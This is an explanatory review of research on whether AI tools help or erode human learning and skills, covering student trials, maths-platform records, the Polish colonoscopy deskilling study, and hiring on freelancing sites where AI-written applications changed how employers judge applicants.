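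Both test results are uncertain. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test, for example by looking something up, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but chance is harder to rule out there (*p* = 0.068). Still, both estimates favour the AI group, and they don't support the idea that chatbots always harm learning.

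The fixed time limit may explain much of the difference from other studies. Both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes, but the group with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes an essay early can stop working. Contractor and Reyes do not claim that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall.

Students who had used AI also judged its effect more accurately. Both groups estimated how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. The group without access estimated a gain of 25.5 points, while the group with access estimated 3.0, close to the actual 3.9. Experience with AI alone doesn't guarantee accurate judgment, since the Turkish pupils had used it and still misjudged their learning.

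Kestin and colleagues also obtained a favourable result with an AI tutor in a college physics course. They compared the tutor with active learning in class, where students work on problems and discuss them instead of listening to a lecture. This is a more demanding comparison than with students who study alone. However, students could choose how long to spend with the tutor, so the result reflects both how well it taught and how long they worked. The tutor was also built for teaching, while the Middlebury result concerns the kind of chatbot that most students use.

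### Averages across many studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many such studies, find positive effects on average. They usually report *g*, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Fan cites one that found a gain of 0.7 from using ChatGPT, but that gain was in performance, which can improve without learning. Another, on mathematics education, found a gain of 0.42, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.72. It came with a warning about substantial publication bias.

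Studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing. Because of this publication bias, an average of the published studies overstates the effect. Small studies make the problem worse, because they usually reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated their result. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards. The true average is therefore probably lower than these meta-analyses suggest. In their own comparison, Contractor and Reyes report an average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies.

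Selection can also work in the other direction. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) reviewed 70 studies in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* and reported overreliance and weaker independent learning. They set out to examine risks, so their review lists what can go wrong but does not estimate how often it does.

Averages also hide large differences between students. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, found an overall gain of 0.609. Students who were good at planning and monitoring their own study gained 0.863, compared with 0.284 for those who were poor at it. The kind of model seems to matter less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because classroom tasks rarely needed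 more than the older versions could do.

### Ten years of maths records

Most experiments on learning with AI last minutes or weeks and involve about a thousand people at most. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of AI in the records of ALEKS, an online maths program that more than four million students use each year. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.

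The records do not show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to give to a chatbot. If students use AI to avoid work, they should start to spend less time on word problems but not on graph problems. Changes that affect both kinds equally, such as a weaker intake of students, cancel out in the comparison.

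The researchers fitted this model to 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025:

log(study time) = topic effect + quarter effect + *β* × *q*

The last term applies only to word problems, and *q* is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (zero before then). For college students, *β* was −0.0284, so after 11 quarters their study time on word problems was e^(11 × −0.0284), about 0.73, times what it would otherwise have been. The reported fall is 26.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 34%.

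High-school students spent 31.3% less time and middle-school students 9.0% less, while ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no detectable change. That pattern fits AI use, since older students have freer access to chatbots. Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems, so the drop in time does not continue an earlier trend.

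Many US colleges use a version of ALEKS to decide which maths course a new student should take. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when they took this assessment unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

To see whether students had learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues used a similar model for the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Over 11 quarters, the odds on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems when students were supervised and rose by 85% when they were not. For a student who would once have got 70% of word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds reduces that to about 64%. An 85% rise increases it to about 81%, so a college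 that relied on unsupervised tests would think its students were improving.

The supervised result rests on only 6,698 answers on 66 topics. ALEKS normally chooses each question based on how the student is doing, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only the roughly one question in 30 that the program assigns at random. If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.037). The confidence interval for the fall in the odds of a correct answer runs from 2% to 44%, so the student who once got 70% right could now get anywhere from 57% to just under 70%.

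Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation fits both the fall under supervision and the rise without it. The rise is very hard to explain unless students used AI during unsupervised tests, but the fall could have a separate cause. If students' reading got worse after 2020, when the data on answers begin, they would have done worse on word problems than on graph problems whether or not they studied with AI. The records are strong evidence that students changed how they work, but weaker evidence that they learned less as a result.

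Records from China show a similar pattern. Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 secondary pupils for 30 months, according to PPC Land. When pupils used AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and homework time fell by about a third, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, the full gap in entrance exams took about two years to appear, so a one-term trial could miss much of the harm. The pupils reported their own AI use and nobody assigned it at random, so those who used it may already have been falling behind.

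### Tutors that hold back the answer

If copying causes the harm, a tutor that gives hints should reduce that harm, and one seems to have done so in Turkey. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly assigned some learners to be steered away from handing their work to the AI, while others used the same tool freely. The methods included hint-giving tutors, written advice and a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a structured tutor than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in questions less often but did not improve their exam scores.

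These gains are relative to people who used AI without guidance. The Turkish tutor's gain of 0.18 standard deviations is one of them, but students who used that tutor did no better than students who used the textbook. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can improve on ordinary teaching. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who led the Turkish trial with Osbert Bastani, also worked on this trial.

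The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied maths, statistics and business subjects. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or wait a term. The tools included coaches that asked questions, practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

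Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. The margins of error are wide (0.02 to 0.51 for classes) because the analysis of learning included only 44 class-terms from the experiment itself. The researchers also could not tell which kind of tool worked. Part of the gain may have come from instructors thinking more carefully about a course because they were building a tool for it.

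A tutor that gives hints also works only if students use it. In Turkey, staff made sure that pupils opened no other website, but a student at home who gets a hint and wants the answer can ask another chatbot. A tutor can also withhold too much. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of revising their work were nearly three times as high for those who received specific advice from an AI as for those who received only prompts to reflect. Many beginners did not know what to do with these prompts.

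### Who does the thinking

The leading explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they work out the answer themselves and the AI explains, questions or corrects, while copying the AI's answer raises their score without teaching them. This would explain why GPT-4 harmed pupils in Turkey and GPT-4o helped students at Middlebury, where the most common use was to ask for explanations.

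The Middlebury chat logs fit this account. Students who had the AI do the work for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. A week later, without AI, their essays were slightly worse than that group's. But only 9% of the AI users worked this way, probably about seven people. Contractor and Reyes note that among the Chinese pupils, the harm fell mainly on those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as the other pupils scored just as well in exams.

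The explanation remains unproven because no experiment has randomly assigned the mental work that people do. Fan distinguishes this work from the tool that researchers give people. Researchers have randomised the tool, and it does affect learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who got help that ChatGPT had written in advance had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. But a student given hints can click through them without thinking, and a student given a full solution can study it line by line. Evidence about the mental work comes from people who chose their own approach, and the fraction experiment shows how much such people can differ from the start.

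Study time is a rival explanation, or perhaps part of the same one. AI users learned more when everyone studied for the same time, and the signs of harm in the school and college records came with large falls in study time. If study time explains the results, a student who copies an answer and spends the time saved on another problem may lose little.

Learners can also improve when they do the work themselves and AI evaluates it. In a trial with 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. To test the explanation directly, Fan proposes experiments that vary whether AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the learner's attempt. Researchers would link each person's chat records, with consent, to later tests taken without AI.

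## Studies of workers' skills after AI enters the job

People who learned their job before AI arrived have skills to lose, so studies of them can test for deskilling in the strict sense. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the classic version of the concern about deskilling for factories, power stations and aircraft.

### Why automation removes practice

Engineers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. But they leave the operators with the tasks that nobody could automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

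Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and Bainbridge argued that skill fades without practice. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. After watching an automatic system for a long time, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary running demands.

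Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. One remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift.

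The argument about practice doesn't depend on speed, so it also applies to a lawyer checking an AI-written contract, who has more time than an operator facing a failing reactor. There is some evidence for it in office work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

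Airline pilots keep some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. All had trained to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised this at least sometimes. Even so, their manual skills were mostly intact. On the approach to the airport area, they went off course in 1 of 48 cases when flying by hand on basic instruments and in none of 48 on autopilot.

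The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking involved in flying. They struggled to track the plane's position without a map display, decide on the next navigational step and notice failed instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost. Still, the result is a bad sign for people who check AI work, since checking depends on thinking skills.

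### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system, made by Olympus, is an image-recognition tool, not a language model. It analyses the video as the doctor works and marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

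The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared their unassisted examinations in the three months or so before AI arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

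When the doctors had AI, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%). That was three points above the rate without AI in the same period, but below the rate before AI was introduced. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, says this raises a question about earlier randomised trials in which AI improved detection. If doctors in those trials were already used to AI, they may have done worse than usual without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it was.

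The detection rate with AI is also a possible reason for caution about the study. If something else changed at the four centres that winter, such as the mix of patients, it would have lowered detection on days with AI as well as on days without it.

### What the critics found

The later group of patients was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%). Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences affect the detection rate in opposite directions. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than in the earlier group, which would reduce a detection rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%.

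That adjustment covers only what the researchers recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that unmeasured differences between the groups probably remain, and that it is unclear how patients came to be in the later group. The reason for the examination matters a great deal, because patients being monitored after earlier growths are much more likely to have another, but it was unknown for 37% of patients.

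In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may also have missed more because they were tired or hurried, as the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. But these figures leave out screening examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of non-screening examinations. However, the sudden intake from the waiting list is a good reason to suspect that the later patients differed in ways the researchers did not record.

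Roughly two-thirds of the fall also came from five of the 19 doctors. These five, the only women, went from finding adenomas in 37.5% of patients to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If each group had kept its old rate, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients and the men in about 13 more. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with unusually high rates may have drifted back towards normal. That could explain why rates fell furthest at those centres, but not why the average across all four fell.

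The critics' argument about other measures of detection is weaker. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that these measures did not decline significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was proportionally about the same as the drop in the detection rate, and it just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.071).

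Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before (0.062 per examination, then 0.063) and slightly more cancers (6, then 8). This is reassuring because these growths are the most dangerous. But they are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a one-fifth drop in the number found.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost ability. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking growths. Budzyń's team had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they hurried on days without AI.

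A missed growth is equally dangerous to the patient whether the doctor has lost the skill or is not using it, but the remedies differ. A reminder or a minimum inspection time might restore attention, while a doctor who has lost the skill needs retraining. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a third possibility, "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, much like Bainbridge's spell of manual control. Replying to this and other letters, three of the study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

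### A trial that would settle it

The Polish centres used the date to decide which patients were examined with AI. This allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without AI, but all the doctors were exposed to it, so there is no control group for changes in their skills. To measure deskilling, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI.

In such a trial, every doctor would first work without AI for a few months. Half of them, chosen at random, would then get AI while the others continued without it. After perhaps a year, the researchers would take the AI away and compare the two groups on similar patients. Changes in the season, the workload or the waiting list would affect both groups alike. Measuring inspection times and testing the doctors again some weeks later would help to distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill.

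Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in turn. These need fewer doctors than trials with separate groups, but any skill lost in the first period could carry over into the second, so separate groups would give a clearer comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a trial would need about 820 examinations in each group if every examination were independent. In practice it would need more, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

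### Later studies of colonoscopy

Nobody appears to have run this trial yet, and later studies have not repeated the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with a system called GI Genius, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The Polish study used a different measure, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

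| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After AI was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the study suggests that a large loss is unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

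The study was not randomised either. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some harm caused by AI. Three of them performed only 14 to 25 examinations in that phase. And because the study excluded polyps under 5 mm, it would have missed a decline in finding them.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on this. It analysed 4,712 patients seen between 2021 and 2023 at a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years,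 even though AI was still in use in the other rooms. Here too, doctors may have improved with experience, which would hide a loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, trivial growths. Doctors in the study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and more large adenomas. Invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so some of the difference may instead reflect differences between the patients, although the researchers had matched the two groups. The finding is about how doctors perform with AI, so it doesn't show what happens to their skills without it.

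### Workers who kept or gained skill

Some workers seem to learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents whose company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested replies during live chats. The 5,172 agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). The gain was 30% to 34% among novices and less skilled agents and small among the most experienced.

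During outages of the AI assistant, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned something from its suggestions. Agents did not choose when the outages happened, so the result is less likely to reflect which agents chose to work without AI. But the result concerns speed, and agents can work faster without giving better answers.

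Cruces and colleagues tested a different kind of office work in a randomised experiment. Between September and November 2025, they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, to imagine receiving an email from their boss about a business problem. Participants studied several sources of information, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an AI assistant running GPT-4.1 and the others worked alone. Participants earned more money for better answers. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered further questions without AI, including one about the root cause of the problem.

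AI raised scores on the main task by 1.242 standard deviations among less educated people (those who had completed less than half of a degree after high school) and by 0.834 among the rest. This cut the gap between the two groups by three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations. In the follow-up without AI, less educated people who had used AI earlier scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than less educated people who hadn't. More educated people who had used AI also scored slightly higher than those who hadn't, but chance could explain that difference.

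The AI users were therefore no worse off without AI, and some had kept a small part of their gain. However, the follow-up was about the problem they had just worked on, so it shows that they understood their own reply reasonably well, but not that they could solve a new problem alone. The experiment also took only about 21 minutes, so it is weak evidence about people who rely on AI at work for years.

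Participants who relied heavily on the assistant produced good replies even if they put in little effort, but they did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task. The pattern was similar among students, and in both cases participants chose their own level of effort.

The type of tool may explain some of the difference between the support agents and the Polish doctors. A suggested reply shows an agent how to handle a problem, and the agent can reuse the wording later. A box around a growth shows a doctor where to look at that moment, but the doctor learns little from it about how to search the rest of the bowel. No study has compared the two kinds of help directly.

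### Juniors who never become experts

Bainbridge's concern about later generations may prove the more serious one. Junior lawyers learn partly by reviewing routine documents, and junior programmers by fixing small bugs. AI can now do much of this work. Employers who give it to AI save money immediately, but in ten years fewer people may be able to tell whether the AI's work is any good. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because the juniors it trains can leave for a competitor.

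There is little direct evidence on trainees. Engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored lower on a later quiz, but the study covered only one task. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials covering 3,158 patients and found that trainees detected more adenomas while using AI. It says the priority for future research is how trainees later perform without AI. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports an editorial warning that AI could be a crutch for trainees, causing gaps in their skills that stay hidden until they have to work without it.

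It does not always matter if juniors never learn a skill. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The example is encouraging for skills that better technology makes unnecessary, but less so for the skill of judging AI's work, which people will need for as long as they are responsible for the result.

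Junior workers also can't learn on the job if they aren't hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from US payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held up. This is consistent with AI replacing entry-level work.

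Factors other than AI could also have reduced the hiring of young workers. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in occupations exposed to AI, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Firms that want to shrink often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which accounts for shocks that affect a whole company equally, but not for a company's decision to stop hiring junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. Payroll records also don't measure skills, so they can't show whether the juniors who are hired are learning less than their predecessors did.

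## Records of hiring and publishing before and after AI writing tools

A well-written application used to help employers choose among applicants, because writing one took effort. Records from freelancing sites and from preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, show what happened when AI made good writing easy to produce and people kept using it to judge applicants and papers.

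### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines hiring on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers respond with a price and a short written proposal. Employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so they need a quick way to choose. Galdin and Silbert's study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024.

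To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, Galdin and Silbert had Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the job and understood how complex it was. Four were about general quality, such as clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience. The overall score is

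score = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

so it runs from 0 to 18, and tailoring counts double. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no tailoring points. On a small sample, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
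| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per extra point | +1.7 points | none |

Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal gave a freelancer the same advantage as charging $25.67 less, when the average asking price was $149. Employers wanted signs that the freelancer had read the job post and thought about it. Points for general qualities, such as correct English and a professional tone, made no detectable difference to them.

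Freelancers took only about a minute and a half, on average, to apply after opening a job post. When the same person spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher, and hired freelancers who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool. By 2024, proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, more than twice the old average, and those that took longer scored lower. The estimated relationship between the score and good work was now zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way, which rules out a relationship as strong as the old one. Employers gave the score less weight but still paid something for a higher one, even though it no longer predicted how well the job would go.

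### What the model adds

The records don't show whether employers ended up with less able freelancers. The share of jobs filled was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. These figures are reassuring, but AI may also have helped weaker coders finish their jobs, which would hide any decline in the quality of hires.

To isolate the effect of writing, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each freelancer in the model has a level of ability and a cost of doing the job. Able freelancers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, so they tend to write better ones. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals and must choose using only the price and facts such as the freelancer's reputation and country.

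In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers with high costs lost the most (24%), because they could no longer show employers why they charged more. In the model's estimates, reputation, country and the other visible facts account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, and able freelancers tend to have slightly higher costs, so choosing by price favours weaker ones. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired weaker workers but paid about 5% less, while freelancers as a group were 4% worse off.

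These effects are simulated, and nobody has counted able coders who lost work. Galdin and Silbert inferred freelancers' ability from the effort they put into their proposals and the prices they asked, not from a test. In the simulation, proposals are completely uninformative, though real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The simulation also leaves out any help AI gives with the coding itself.

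### The site's own letter writer

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the arrival of the same site's AI tool more closely, using data on 5.5 million applications over eight months in 2023. The tool drafted a proposal with one click, but only for freelancers on certain paid plans, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers measured tailoring by how many words a proposal shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. This measure is cruder than Galdin and Silbert's because a proposal can repeat an employer's words without making sense.

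Using the tool raised this measure by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seems to have raised the chance of an employer starting a conversation by 3.6 percentage points, from about 7%. The second result is only weakly significant, and the benefit faded after two months. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the tool, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-4's effects had already settled.

Tailoring lost much of its value across the site. The link between shared words and getting a conversation weakened by 51%, and the link with getting an offer by 79%. Only 17% of the proposals came from the tool, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so they had reason to doubt all of them. A freelancer could therefore gain by using AI while making everyone's proposals less convincing, including those written without AI.

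Most freelancers sent the tool's draft with little or no editing. When the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about half the average offer rate for AI-written proposals. Freelancers may edit most when a job suits them, so editing may not explain the whole difference.

### Better letters but no more interviews

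Cover letters for permanent jobs are longer and more personal than freelance proposals, which take two minutes. In *Labor Market Signals*, forthcoming in the Journal of Labor Economics, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with such letters too. In spring 2024 they had 137 students at two Dutch universities write a letter to one of four large companies, such as Philips or PwC. About half could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Two recruiters from the chosen company rated each letter without knowing about the experiment.

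Job application letters by students with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than those by students without it, and weaker letters improved most. The clearest gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs, but getting an interview depended on the letter's clarity and the section on why the applicant wanted the job. ChatGPT did not significantly improve either, though nearly three-quarters of the students had asked it for help with that section. It cut language errors by more than a third, but it also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

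Recruiters were not significantly more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT, but the study was too small to show that AI makes no difference. The results are compatible with anything from slightly worse odds of a higher interview rating to odds more than twice as good. The recruiters also only said how likely they would be to invite each student. Newer models may write about motivation far better than GPT-3.5 did.

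In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters each rated five of the letters. Those asked to spot the ones written with ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Others knew which letters had been written with ChatGPT. They didn't mark those letters down, but they rated the best letters higher when they knew a person had written them unaided, and were much more willing to interview the writer.

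### When AI makes writing more informative

AI doesn't have to make writing a worse guide to ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, set out a model in which the quality of a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business proposal, is

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

In the model everyone ends up making the same effort, so effort doesn't help readers to tell people apart. A reader who makes the best possible use of the pitch will misjudge expertise by an average squared error of

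(1 − *ρ*²) × variance of expertise

where *ρ* is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. Suppose that expertise, chance and the AI boost each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the error is 0.50. If AI helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.67, because the boost adds variation that tells the reader nothing. If AI helps novices more (a covariance of −0.5 between boost and expertise), it rises to 0.88. But if AI helps experts more (a covariance of 0.5), it falls to 0.44, and readers judge people better than they did before AI.

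Cowgill and colleagues describe a real example of that last case. In an informal test, a professional artist and a novice each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. AI improved both people's work, but the artist's improved more because the artist knew which techniques and styles to ask for.

In 2023 Cowgill and colleagues had 343 people write pitches for a job or a start-up, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each pitch alone and then again with ChatGPT. Then 801 people with experience of hiring or investing, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely it was that each writer had real experience.

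The researchers report that ChatGPT reduced accuracy by 4% to 9%, but the evidence is mixed. Evaluators became about 4% less certain, and errors rose by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance.

The pitches were poor evidence of experience even without AI, so AI could not destroy much information here. On average, evaluators gave people with real experience a 47% chance of having it and people without any a 43% chance. Their error was higher than the 0.25 they would have had by answering "50%" every time.

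ChatGPT improved accuracy for writers from countries where English is not the main language. It helped the experts among them more than the novices, perhaps because the experts knew the terms of their field and could tell when ChatGPT got them wrong. Poor English had hidden some of their expertise, and ChatGPT made it easier to see.

### From signs of skill to price

Signs of skill other than writing have also lost value. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on another site, Upwork, through 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. They used a statistical model to predict how much work each freelancer would get, based on the freelancer's price and profile, which includes education, past jobs, clients' feedback and a self-description. They then measured how much each part contributed to the prediction.

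After ChatGPT's release, signs of skill became about 7.8% less important and price about 1.1% more important in the fields most exposed to AI, relative to fields with no exposure. Work also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and a strong profile became less of an advantage. These changes were largest towards the end of the period.

The ease of writing with AI cannot fully explain this, because a chatbot can polish a profile but cannot supply years of good reviews. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients now expect AI to even out the quality of the work, so they see less reason to pay for a highly skilled person. Choosing the cheaper freelancer is sensible if clients are right about that, but if they are wrong, they will get worse work, and some may not be able to tell. The records show only whom clients hired, so they can't show whether clients are right.

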